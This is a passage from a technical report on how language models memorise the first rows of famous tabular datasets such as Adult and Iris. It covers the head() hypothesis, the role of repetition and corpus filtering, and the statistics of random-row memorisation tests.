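The researchers conclude that larger models and closed models are more contaminated. They cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of being closed with their data, because they lacked the computing power to run more than the smallest version of each open model. They used the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, while Bordt and colleagues used the one with 70 billion.

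Newer versions also usually scored higher than older ones from the same developer, with two exceptions that probably reflect changes in how the models respond to requests more than changes in what they memorised. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information to answer questions that Gemini 1.0 had answered. Gemma 2 lost points because it wrote computer code when it should have named a dataset.

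### Models from 2025 and 2026

The evidence on recent models is thinner, but the first-rows pattern has not disappeared. Nnona ran the tests of Bordt and colleagues on Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026, using the Adult training file. As described at the start, the model recited the file from row 2 to row 25. On random rows it failed:

- It completed 0 of 25 rows after seeing the ten rows before each one.
- It supplied 0 of 25 missing weights.
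- It got 8 of 25 first tokens right, when always giving the most common token would have got 7.

Nnona also removed values from the other columns, where guessing is easier, and compared Gemini with a statistical classifier trained on the file. Gemini did not beat the classifier by more than chance would explain. For instance, it got 7 of 25 occupations right (28%), while the classifier reached 39%. If Gemini had remembered random records, it should have beaten a method that could use only the relations between columns.

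Nnona's generated records have the same problem as those in the workshop paper, but in a more extreme form. Roughly 700 of every 1,000 records were copies, and these came from only 22 to 24 distinct rows, each appearing about 30 times. Almost all of these rows were among the first 27 in the file.

The remaining copies were of row 99 and row 32,560, the second-to-last row, so the model may have memorised a little of the end of Adult. GPT-4 may have done the same. In the feature completion run on Adult that Bordt and colleagues printed, one of its wrong answers was 151910, the weight of the third-to-last record, although a single match could be a coincidence. Row completion at random positions would almost never detect this, because the last few rows, like the first few, are a tiny part of the file.

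*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a different task from recalling whole rows, by removing an entire class from a dataset. For Iris, this would mean showing the model every flower of two species and asking it to label the flowers of the third. A method that learned only from the prompt would score about zero, because the correct label never appears among the examples. Claude labelled the missing class almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and largely correctly on Wine and a bank dataset.

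The researchers treat this as a test of memorisation. It covers records from the whole file, so it shows that Claude's familiarity with these datasets extends beyond the first rows. But it does not require verbatim recall. A model that knows *Iris setosa* has much smaller petals than the other two species could label every setosa correctly without remembering a single row, so the result could come from what this report calls knowledge or learning.

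For newer models too, the header test alone cannot show whether they recall a dataset throughout or only at the start, so the heart-disease result for GPT-4o in *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* does not answer the question. The open models that Silvestri and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS from 2025, failed the header test on Adult as well as the tests on random rows. *Cleaning or Recalling?* tested 2026 models on blocks of consecutive rows, but from datasets where the next row was often predictable.

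Nnona's tests cover one model and one dataset. They show that a 2026 model can still recall the start of Adult without recalling the rest, but Adult was the dataset on which results varied least across the earlier models. Testing Titanic and OpenML Diabetes would be more informative, because GPT-4 had memorised much of both in 2023, while most of the open models of 2024 recalled only their first rows.

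## Why are first rows memorised when later rows are not?

The most likely reason is that a table's first rows occur in training data far more often than its later rows. Bordt and colleagues suggested this as a hypothesis in a footnote to their workshop paper. Nobody has tested it with a controlled experiment on tables, but experiments on other kinds of text show that repetition increases memorisation enough to produce the pattern.

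### The head() hypothesis

Most people who analyse data in Python load their tables with the pandas library. They usually check a new table by calling the function head(), which prints the first five rows by default. Many then publish their work as Jupyter notebooks, which show code together with its output. Bordt and colleagues argue that every such notebook on Kaggle or a similar site puts another copy of the same few rows online.

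Their evidence is that a web search for a dataset's first rows often finds pages, while a search for random rows does not. This evidence is fairly weak, because a search engine's index differs from a training corpus. Search engines may not index every line of a long data file, and the later rows of Adult are certainly online, because every full copy of the file contains them. A search of a training corpus, like the one by Yang and colleagues discussed later, is better evidence.

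It is easier to confirm that people often call head(). *Towards Scalable Dataframe Systems* (2020) analysed 1 million notebooks from GitHub and found that about 40% used pandas. Among pandas functions, head() was one of the most common, both by total uses and by number of notebooks. These counts come from the code, so they do not show how many notebooks had saved the printed rows or which tables the rows came from.

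Five-row excerpts are too short to explain everything the models recall. The Adult records that GPT-4 copied came largely from the first ten rows, and Gemini 3.6 Flash recited the file as far as row 25. If the models learned these rows from excerpts in the training data, some of the excerpts must have been longer. That is plausible, since users can ask head() for more rows and many websites preview the top of a data file.

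When someone displays a long table without calling head(), pandas prints some rows from the beginning and end and leaves out the middle. If models learn rows from such printouts, they should also recall a few rows from the end of the file. Gemini did copy the second-to-last row of Adult, and one of GPT-4's wrong answers was the weight from the third-to-last row. Two rows are not much evidence, but they are hard to explain by anything special about the start of a file.

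Column names are even easier to explain, because code in a notebook has to name the columns it uses, often many times, even if it never prints a row.

### How repetition leads to recall

Models reproduce text more readily when it is repeated in their training data. Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, summarises the best-known measurements, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. They found that memorisation increases roughly log-linearly with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the prompt. This means that each doubling of the number of copies adds about the same amount to the share of texts that a model can reproduce.

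Carlini and colleagues studied models that others had already trained. In the training data for such models, texts with many copies differ from the rest in other ways too. Licences and standard forms, for instance, are both common and predictable. In controlled experiments, researchers avoid this problem by training new models on data in which they choose how often each text appears.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 83 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages. They added groups of 500 passages from old books and repeated each group a fixed number of times, between 1 and 128. Then they gave the models the opening of each passage and compared the continuation with the original.

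The table shows some of their results. The overlap score measures how much of the next 500 tokens the model reproduced in the right order. Unrelated passages score about 0.18 and a perfect copy scores 1. The last column counts the passages that the largest model continued for 8,000 tokens without an error from a 50-token prompt.

| Copies in training | Overlap, 1 billion parameters | Overlap, 8 billion parameters | Perfect for 8,000 tokens, 8 billion parameters |
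|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0/500 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0/500 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 131/500 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 248/500 |

Eight copies had almost no visible effect on recall, while 64 had a very large one. Xu and colleagues report that recall becomes substantial at about 64 copies for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. The head() hypothesis therefore requires only that later rows be too rare in the training data for the model to recite, not that they be absent.

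The number of copies needed for memorisation also depends on how much other text the training data contains. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all tasks.

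Of the data in these experiments, the biographies are most like rows of a table. Each one filled a fixed template with nine attributes, such as a name, a birthday and a long random identifier. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always inferred missing details after seeing just 16 copies in training. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name. The easier version resembles the feature completion test.

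Commercial models would probably need far more than 16 copies. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the size of the smaller corpus used by Wei and colleagues. If the number of copies needed grew in proportion to the corpus, it would rise from 16 to 2,400. This estimate is rough because Wei and colleagues compared corpora that differed only by a factor of five, and because larger models need fewer copies. But it suggests that a few dozen full copies of Adult could easily be too few, while thousands of notebooks might be enough.

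Timing may widen the gap further. Wei and colleagues also trained models on the inserted texts during only part of their training. Models trained on them in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while those trained on them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. Thousands of notebooks are scattered at random through the training data, so a model sees the first rows again and again throughout training. The few full copies of a file may be far enough apart for the model to forget the later rows in between.

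A model can also learn from rows it cannot recite. After training on four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model in Wei and colleagues' study gave the passage a measurably higher probability than it gave comparable unseen text, but an exact-reproduction measure detected no difference until 16 copies. GPT-3.5 may have been in a similar state with Adult, since it wrote real survey weights but attached them to the wrong records.

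### A hypothetical example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a training corpus contains 100 full copies of Adult, 300 pages that print its first ten rows, and 2,800 notebooks that print its first five. Suppose also that a model cannot recite a row it has seen 100 times or fewer, and that each doubling beyond 100 raises the probability of reciting it by 20 percentage points. The probability of reciting a row with *n* copies is then 0.2 × log₂(*n*/100), limited to the range 0 to 1.

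| Rows of the file | Full copies | Ten-row pages | Five-row notebooks | Total copies | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100 | 300 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 100% |
| 6 to 10 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 400 | 40% |
| 11 to 32,561 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

This model would pass the header test but fail row completion at every random position, even though it had been trained on the whole file 100 times. A larger model might need only half as many copies to start recalling later rows. With the same training data, its probability of completing a later row would be 0.2 × log₂(100/50), or 20%, so it would complete about 50 of 250 random rows. A difference like this could explain why GPT-4 could complete random rows of OpenML Diabetes while the open models recalled only the beginning of the file.

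### What corpus builders remove

Developers do not train on everything they collect. Most of them keep their filtering rules secret, but the team behind StarCoder 2, a family of open models for writing code, published theirs. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe how they built a corpus from public code repositories. Several of their rules target data files:

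- They removed files with more than 100,000 lines.
- For most file types, they removed files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters.
- For almost all types, they removed files in which fewer than 25% of the characters were letters.
- For plain text, JSON and a few other formats, they removed files with more than 512 lines.

The rules on line length and letters would remove some of the famous CSV tables and keep others. Adult's first record is 127 characters long and the others are about as long, so the file would probably be removed. California Housing has one column of words and nine of numbers, and Wine contains only numbers, so both would have too few letters to stay. Iris would stay, because about 37% of the characters in its first record are letters, and Titanic probably would too, because it includes passengers' names.

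That partly matches GPT-4's results on these tables. Wine is the exception, since GPT-4 recalled rows from throughout that file. OpenAI may have used different rules.

Filtering can't explain the pattern by itself, because a rule that deletes a whole file deletes its first rows too. But it would explain the pattern in combination with the head() hypothesis. Filtering removes full copies of a table and leaves the notebooks that print its first few rows, so later rows become rare while the first ones remain.

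Removing duplicates has a similar effect. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped files that were largely the same and kept one from each group. Only one of a hundred identical copies of Adult would remain, but two notebooks that print the same five rows would both survive if the rest of their contents differed enough. This step removed 78% of the Kaggle notebooks they collected.

With those figures, the hypothetical corpus above would keep 1 full copy, 66 ten-row pages and 616 five-row notebooks. The first five rows would appear 683 times and rows after the tenth only once, a ratio of 683 to 1, compared with 32 to 1 before deduplication. The effect depends on the deduplication method, because also removing repeated passages inside otherwise different documents would remove many of the printed rows.

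The rules that Lozhkov and colleagues describe for data files remove whole files and do not trim them. They therefore do not support the simpler explanation that long files were cut short, which would keep the first rows and drop the rest. Lozhkov and colleagues did shorten some other texts. They cut long comments on GitHub to 100 lines by removing the middle, so a table pasted into one would lose its middle rows. They also kept only the first 60 and last 20 lines of long descriptions of code changes.

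### What corpus builders add

Lozhkov and colleagues also deliberately added dataset rows to their corpus. Their Kaggle notebooks came without output, so the code included calls to head() without the printed rows. To give the model more context, they identified the 25% of notebooks that loaded a CSV file and tried to download the data. They succeeded for 8.6% of the notebooks. They put a summary of the table, including its column names, and "four sample rows from the dataset" at the top of each of these.

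The paper does not specify which four rows. *GitHub Issues & Kaggle Notebooks*, Hugging Face's description of a reformatted version of the data, shows a single example, a notebook about Iris. Its first sample row has the measurements 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the same as the first row of the Iris file. If the team had drawn the rows at random, the chance of listing that row first would have been 1 in 150. They probably took the rows from the top of each file, although one example isn't enough to be sure.

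The collection has about 580,000 notebooks. Roughly 50,000 of them received sample rows if the 8.6% refers to all notebooks, or about 12,500 if it refers only to those that loaded a CSV file. Either way, if the sample rows came from the top of each file, the same rows from the most popular datasets must have been copied into many notebooks.

The team's second collection, 4.6 million Jupyter notebooks from public repositories, included printed output. The team merged consecutive code blocks and kept only the last block's output, which would have removed some head() printouts but left many. At least one documented corpus therefore contains opening rows both because people printed them and because the corpus builders added sample rows.

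StarCoder 2 is a specialised model, and no one has reported header test results for it. Its corpus shows that such data exists and that developers use it, but not how often the top of the Adult dataset appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The layout of these excerpts is a problem for the head() hypothesis. The output of head() has aligned columns without commas and a row number before each record. The sample rows in the Iris notebook have a different layout, with the column name next to every value. Yet GPT-4 and Gemini continued Adult as CSV text, with each comma in the right place. Either the training data also contained many excerpts in CSV form, or the models learned the values from one layout and wrote them in another.

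Evidence about the second possibility is mixed. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into training data in two formats. Models tested on these questions in a different format from the one seen in training did worse than on questions they had never seen. But models that had read several paraphrases of a biography could still supply the personal details. When the biographies appeared many times in training, the larger model supplied these details from the name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies.

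If a model continues the first rows of Adult more reliably when the prompt is laid out like the output of head() than when it is in CSV form, it probably learned them from notebooks. None of the published tests described so far compares the two formats.

### Position in the training window

First rows may also be memorised because of their position in the training window. Models are trained on text in windows of fixed length, which were 8,192 tokens long in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. If models memorise the start of a window better than the rest, and a file starts where a window starts, then its first rows are more likely to be memorised even when all rows appear equally often.

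Xu and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind with book passages that each filled exactly one window. Models recited a passage most easily from a short prompt taken from its beginning. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens later, and longer prompts made up for only part of the loss. They call this positional fragility, and attribute it to models using the earliest tokens in a window as anchors for retrieving what follows.

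In a second experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with unrelated text that changed from copy to copy, and left the rest unchanged. After 128 copies, neither the 1-billion nor the 8-billion model could recite the unchanged part, and their overlap scores were no higher than for unrelated texts. The larger model had still learned a good deal, since its perplexity on the true continuation (roughly the number of next tokens it was choosing between at each step) fell from 82 after one copy to 3.6 after 128.

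This could affect tests on tables. If a row of Adult takes about 40 tokens, a window of 8,192 tokens holds about 200 rows, and the whole file fills about 160 windows. The header test begins at the top of the file, where the anchor would be, but the row completion test nearly always begins somewhere else. A model might have stored the later rows in some form and fail to produce them because the prompt starts away from an anchor.

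Three observations suggest that position is not the main cause:

- A model with a strong anchor at the top of the file should be able to continue for a long time. Half of the passages that the 8-billion model had seen 128 times came back perfectly for 8,000 tokens, which would be about 200 rows of Adult. Gemini's recitation of Adult ended at row 25, which looks more like the length of an excerpt.
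- GPT-4 completed most random rows in Titanic, so a position far from the top of a file did not prevent recall there.
- Gemini copied a row from the very end of Adult, where an effect of position would give no advantage.

The experimental conditions also differ from ordinary training. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into windows, so a file can begin anywhere in a window. Wei and colleagues imitated this by inserting their texts between two documents at random places, with a marker on either side to separate the documents. Their models still memorised the texts, so a text does not have to be at the start of a window to be memorised.

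Models may still use the start of a document as an anchor, wherever the document falls in the window. The replaced passages of Xu and colleagues had no marker before the unchanged part, which may be one reason recall failed. But when they made their smallest model ignore the marker at the start of each passage, its recall from the beginning hardly changed, so the opening words seem to have been enough.

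Being at the start of a document is not enough for a passage to be memorised. Leybzon (2024), in *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million documents from the public training data of OLMo 7B. Given the first 32 tokens, the model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 2.19% of the documents. Leybzon did not test passages from later in the documents, so this figure does not show whether openings are memorised more often than later passages.

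### Identifying the next row

Later rows may also be harder to retrieve because the rows before them are a poor cue. In a randomly ordered file, the model has to memorise an arbitrary link between each row and the next. The column names are a much clearer cue for the first row, because the same row nearly always follows them.

Álvarez Lucendo's thesis offers some support for this idea. It proposes that a model memorises a sequence faster when the prompt makes the right continuation easier to identify, which depends mainly on how many earlier tokens the model has to combine. In experiments on artificial sequences, this number predicted which sequences the models learned faster, and in some conditions the models memorised random tokens faster than ordinary language. Similar changes to natural text had no detectable effect, which Álvarez Lucendo attributes to the many redundant cues in language.

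Tables fall between those two cases. Most values in Adult match thousands of records, but the survey weights could serve as identifiers. The weights in a row completion prompt don't help predict the next row statistically, but a model that has memorised the row order can use them to find the prompt's position in the file.

A weak link between rows can explain why GPT-4 had memorised most records of OpenML Diabetes but not their order. GPT-4 also failed the feature completion test on Adult, which a weak link can't explain because the prompt in that test contains no neighbouring rows.

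### Dataset size

The tables that GPT-4 recalled throughout are all small. Iris, Wine, OpenML Diabetes and Titanic each have fewer than 900 rows, while California Housing has 20,640 and Adult has more. This suggests but does not prove that a table has to be small for a model to memorise all of it.

The scikit-learn diabetes table is a counterexample. It has 442 rows, fewer than Titanic, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recalled only the beginning. The head() hypothesis may explain this. Users can load the table with a scikit-learn function without needing a CSV file, so full text copies may be rare, while notebooks can still print the first rows with head(). This case is less certain because a second version of the table has different numbers.

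Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, recalled only the first rows of Wine, which has 178 rows, and of OpenML Diabetes. The datasets' small size was not enough for the model to recall their later rows.

The comparison includes only two large tables, so it is weak evidence that large size prevents full recall. For three of the seven public datasets, GPT-4 recalled only the first rows. Both large tables are among those three, but if size made no difference, this would still happen with a probability of 1 in 7. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, textbooks and code examples can print a 150-row table in full, but a 32,561-row table is too long to print.

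Storage space is unlikely to be the obstacle. According to Álvarez Lucendo, Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store about 3.6 to 3.8 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a model with 1 billion parameters. The Adult dataset is a text file of about 4 megabytes. Its sampling weights, the hardest part to predict, would take at most about 14.4 bits each if the model knew the list of possible values, or around 60 kilobytes in total. However, the rest of the training data also uses this space, and storing rows that rarely appear in training does little to reduce the model's training loss.

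Dataset size also affects the test results. Twenty-five memorised rows are 17% of Iris but less than 0.1% of Adult, so the same number of rows can look like substantial recall in one dataset and none in another.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Copy counts, file size, row order and position all vary together in real datasets, so more tests on famous tables can't fully separate their effects. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge in their longer paper that inserting datasets into a training corpus at random would have been better. They could not do this with OpenAI's models, but Wei and colleagues have since shown how to do it with open models.

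A researcher could generate artificial tables with nearly unique values, so that no model could have seen them or could guess them. The next step would be to insert the tables into a corpus in different ways, chosen at random, and train a model on the result. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Print five rows from the middle of a table in many notebooks, and never print its first rows | The model recalls the five middle rows better than the first rows |
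| Position in the window | Insert only full copies, with some files starting at the beginning of a window and others in the middle | The first rows have an advantage only when the file starts at the beginning of a window |
| Row order | Keep the same order in every copy of one table, and shuffle another table for each copy | Shuffling ruins row completion but not feature completion |
| Table size | Insert tables of 150, 1,500 and 20,000 rows equally often, without excerpts | Recall of random rows falls as the tables get longer |

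The test with the middle rows is the most important because it separates how often rows are printed from where they are in the file. In every real dataset, the most frequently printed rows are also at the top. If rows 10,001 to 10,005 were printed instead, and the model recited those but failed on the first five, position in the file could not be the reason.

Such an experiment would be feasible. At 40 tokens per row, 64 full copies of a table with 20,000 rows contain about 51 million tokens, or 0.05% of a corpus of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues inserted about 80 million tokens in total without harming their models' general abilities. Xu and colleagues needed roughly 600 hours of GPU time to train a model with 1 billion parameters on a slightly smaller corpus. A model of that size needs many copies before it recites anything, so it would be sensible to repeat the main comparison with a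 model of 8 billion parameters, which Xu and colleagues trained in about 3,060 GPU hours.

Two easier checks would work on existing models. The first is to prompt a model with rows from near the end of Adult and test whether it can recite the last few rows that follow. Better recall there than in the middle would support printed excerpts over position as the explanation. The second is to count how often each row of a popular table occurs in a public training corpus, such as OLMo's, and compare the counts with the rows that the model trained on it can recite. Iris is the natural choice because it is the only one of the five tables on which OLMo 7B passed a test of random rows, but its many nearly identical rows would make the counts hard to interpret.

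## How many random rows must be tested, and what does a score of zero show?

A researcher would have to test all 32,561 rows to measure exactly how much of Adult a model can recite. In practice, researchers test a sample, and their conclusions depend on its size and how they drew it. GPT-4's score of 0 out of 250 on random rows rules out recall of most of the file, but the model might still be able to recite the first hundred rows, or three hundred scattered through the file.

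### The share of rows a model can reproduce

Testing random rows estimates *p*, the share of a file's rows that a model reproduces exactly under a fixed prompt. If the model reproduces 10 of Adult's 32,561 rows, *p* is 0.03%. At temperature 0, the model either always reproduces a given row or never does, so *p* is a fixed number.

The share *p* can depend on the prompt. On OpenML Diabetes, GPT-4 supplied 32% of the next rows in the row completion test but 97% of the missing risk scores in the feature completion test. Because the two tests estimate different shares, 0 out of 25 on each cannot be combined into 0 out of 50.

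If every row is equally likely to be drawn, the proportion of correct answers equals *p* on average, wherever in the file the recalled rows are. A test of the first rows gives a biased estimate, because those are the rows a model is most likely to have memorised. GPT-4 continued Adult for seven rows without a mistake, which would put *p* at 100%. If it can recite only the first ten rows, that estimate is more than 3,000 times too high. A longer header test would do little to reduce this bias.

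### What zero correct answers rule out

Suppose a model can reproduce a share *p* of the rows. A randomly chosen row is one it can't reproduce with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such rows in a row have probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a score of zero becomes. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a score of zero has a probability of exactly 5%:

```
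(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*.

| Random rows tested, none correct | Upper bound on *p* | Shortcut 3/*n* | Upper bound in rows of Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 8,429 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 3,677 |
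| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 961 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 388 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 97 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 32 |

GPT-4's score of 0 out of 250 is compatible with recall of up to about 390 rows of Adult. If the model could recite even 5% of the file, a score of zero would be practically impossible. But if it could recite 100 of the rows that the test could draw, it would still score zero in about 46% of samples.

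The 95% means that if the true share were 1.2% or more, at least 95% of random samples of 250 rows would contain a row that the model can reproduce. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, and its upper end for 0 out of 250 is 1.5%. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is useless here because it gives 0% plus or minus 0%.

A model that could recite one row in ten would still have a 7% chance of scoring zero on a test of 25 random rows. Nnona's result for Gemini 3.6 Flash on Adult, 0 out of 25, is therefore consistent with more than 3,600 memorised rows. It contradicts the idea that Gemini has memorised the whole file, but it is much weaker evidence that recall stops near the top than GPT-4's score of 0 out of 250.

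GPT-4 correctly supplied 1 of 250 missing median incomes in California Housing. That one correct answer raises the upper bound from 1.2%, the value for a score of zero, to 1.9%, which does not change the overall conclusion.

The formula assumes that the file is much larger than the sample. In a small file, each tested row noticeably reduces the number left, so the same score rules out more. In their 2023 workshop paper, Bordt, Nori and Caruana also tested GPT-4 on the scikit-learn diabetes table, which has 442 rows. If they drew their 250 targets without repeats, GPT-4's score of zero leaves room for only about three rows that it could complete, besides the first 15, which the test can't reach. (With four such rows among the 427 possible targets, a sample of 250 would miss all of them only 3% of the time.)

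Silvestri and colleagues report 182 correct row completions out of 250 on Iris, which has only 150 rows, so some rows must have been tested more than once. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 adds no information, so the effective sample is at most 150 rows, and any interval calculated from 250 is too narrow.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of rows to test. A score of zero rules out recall of 10% of a long file after 29 rows, 1% after 299, and 0.1% after 2,995. Time is rarely a good reason to stop at 25 rows. In three runs that Bordt and colleagues printed, GPT-4 took between 51 seconds and 1 minute 50 seconds to answer 25 prompts, so 250 prompts would take less than 20 minutes.

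### Why the header test and random rows can disagree

A sample of 250 random rows from Adult has a 7.4% chance of including any of the first ten. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − 10/32,561, and 0.99969^250 is about 0.926. In the row completion test, the chance of testing any of those ten rows is zero. A model that can recite the first ten rows and nothing else will therefore pass the header test and almost always score zero on random rows. Both results are correct because the header test measures recall of those ten rows, while the random-row test estimates average recall over the whole file.

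Gemini's results on Adult are consistent in the same way. Nnona showed Gemini the ten rows before each target, so among the rows it had recited, only rows 11 to 25 could be targets. The chance that 25 random targets included any of those 15 rows was about 1%.

Random sampling is the right way to estimate *p*, but it is inefficient for finding a small patch of memorised rows when a researcher already has a good guess about where it is. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the first ten rows, a researcher would have to test about 8,400 different rows, a quarter of the file. The header test finds those ten rows with four prompts.

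### Sampling by position

A researcher can divide the file into bands and sample rows from each band separately, a method called stratified sampling. For the Adult dataset, sensible bands are rows 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and 1,001 to 32,561. The bands are narrowest at the top of the file because recall is likely to change fastest there.

The prompt has to be the same in every band, or it could cause differences between bands. Feature completion is the most convenient test because it works for any row. Row completion doesn't work for the first row, which has only the column names above it. A researcher who prefers row completion could show five preceding rows every time and start at row 6. The tabmemcheck package has a setting for the number of preceding rows, according to its PyPI page.

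The counts in the following example are invented. The researcher uses 500 prompts and tests every row in the first two bands, so those bands have no sampling error. The third band has a two-sided 95% interval, and the fourth has the one-sided bound for a score of zero.

| Rows of the file | Rows in band | Tested | Correct | Share recalled | Estimated rows recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
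| 11 to 100 | 90 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 18 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 150 | 3 | 2% (0.4% to 5.7%) | 18 (4 to 52) |
| 1,001 to 32,561 | 31,561 | 250 | 0 | 0% (up to 1.2%) | 0 (up to 376) |

To estimate *p* for the whole file, the researcher weights each band's share by the fraction of the file that the band contains:

```
p = 0.03% × 1.00  +  0.28% × 0.20  +  2.76% × 0.02  +  96.93% × 0
  = 0.14%, or 46 rows
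```

The model got 31 of 500 prompts right, or 6.2%. Without sampling weights, this would suggest that it can recite about 2,000 rows. The raw percentage is 44 times too high because a fifth of the prompts tested the first hundred rows.

The upper limits add up to 456 rows, or 1.4% of the file. The two limits based on sampling have a 2.5% and a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 92.5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last band. If the researcher tested 1,000 rows there and still found none correct, that band's limit would fall from 376 rows to 94.

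The researcher would have learned much less about the top of the file by spreading the same 500 prompts evenly over all its rows. If the model could recite 46 rows, about half of such samples would contain none of them and would score zero.

Testing all of the first hundred rows also helps to separate the explanations for the pattern. If models learn first rows from printouts, recall should drop sharply after the number of rows people usually print, such as five or ten. If models instead learn text at the start of a training window better, recall would more likely decline gradually. The last ten rows are also worth testing separately, because Gemini copied the second-to-last row of Adult, and a sample of 250 rows from the whole file would probably miss the end as well as the beginning.

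### Choosing the rows and writing the prompts

Row 50 can be a different record in different copies of a dataset, so researchers should publish the copy they used or a checksum that identifies it. For example, the tabmemcheck package treats the first line of a CSV file as the column names, according to PyPI, but the official Adult download keeps the column descriptions in a separate file. Anyone who tests those training records without adding a line of names will lose the first record and move every other record up by one.

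Duplicate rows should not be targets, because a model can get one right by having seen the other copy, perhaps in the same prompt. Even in Iris, 2% of the rows are duplicates. They should stay in the file, though, because deleting them would change which rows come before each target, and the prompts would no longer match the text that the model may have seen in training. The estimate then applies only to rows that occur once.

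The target must not appear in its own prompt. This is easy to get wrong when the prompt contains worked examples from the same file, as the published prompts for row completion and feature completion do. A simple safeguard is to set aside a few rows as examples and never use them as targets. Each target also needs a new conversation, so that the model can't read the answer in an earlier prompt.

Researchers should choose the rows, and decide how many to test, before they see any output. If a model can recite 5% of a file's rows, a random sample of 25 rows will score zero 28% of the time. A researcher who draws five such samples has an 80% chance of getting at least one zero, and reporting only that one would make it look as if the model had memorised nothing. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the random seed and every result.

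Rows that are close together are not independent evidence, because a model that has memorised a passage can often recite several consecutive rows. If a researcher picks 25 random places in Adult and tests ten consecutive rows at each, the total is 250 rows. But if the model recites either all ten or none at each place, the test has only 25 independent results, and a score of zero gives a bound of 11%, not the 1.2% that 250 independent rows would give.

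With 250 independently chosen positions in Adult and 16 rows in each block (15 to show and one to predict), about 29 pairs of blocks will overlap by chance. The bound still holds, because its formula depends only on how the researcher chose the targets. The overlap matters when the analysis treats neighbouring answers as independent for some other purpose, such as comparing two prompts, or when someone reuses the same rows in several tests and counts each result as new evidence. In those cases, it is safest to treat each group of overlapping blocks as one observation.

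### Unpublished rows as a control

A score above zero may not show memorisation when the missing values, such as people's occupations, are partly predictable, because a language model can guess some of them. Nnona used a statistical classifier as a baseline, but a classifier may be better or worse at guessing than a language model.

Unpublished rows from the same source provide a more direct baseline. The model can use its general knowledge equally well on both kinds of row, but it can have memorised only the published ones. Suppose it gets 100 of 250 occupations right in published rows (40%) and 75 of 250 in unpublished rows (30%). A gap that large in favour of the published rows would arise by chance about 1 time in 100, so memorisation is the likely explanation. Establishing a gap of 2 percentage points with the same certainty would take about 6,250 rows of each kind.

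Suitable rows are hard to find for famous datasets. Adult's test file was split off at random, but it is also public, so a model may have seen it in training. Newer records are a poor substitute because they may be easier or harder to predict. ACS Income, for example, resembles Adult but describes 2022 instead of 1994.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a difference in dates can mislead a test for training data. An earlier method had seemed able to tell Wikipedia articles in a model's training data from later articles the model could not have seen. Maini and colleagues replaced the first group with other old articles that were also absent from the training data. The method still separated the two groups about as well, scoring 0.7 where guessing gives 0.5, so it was detecting the articles' age. When both groups came from a random split of the same collection,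 the score fell to about 0.5.

Their own method compares published and unpublished texts without asking the model to recite anything:

1. The data's owner supplies a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and an unpublished set from the same source.
2. The researchers split both sets in half. For each text in the first halves they calculate 52 measures of how familiar it is to the model, most of them based on the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens.
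3. They fit a linear regression that combines the measures so as to separate suspect texts from unpublished ones as well as possible.
4. They apply this combination to the second halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar on average.

No single measure is reliable for a single text, but averaging over many texts can reveal a small difference. Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. The method detected training in all 20 parts of that data using 1,000 texts or fewer, and it gave no false positives when the model had seen neither set. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

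In principle, this comparison could detect training that a score of zero misses. A model may have been trained on all of Adult a few times and be unable to reproduce the later rows, yet still assign them slightly higher probability than unpublished ones. A researcher could also run the comparison separately for each band of the file. However, Maini and colleagues tested ordinary text, and table rows have far fewer tokens than most documents, so the comparison might need more rows.

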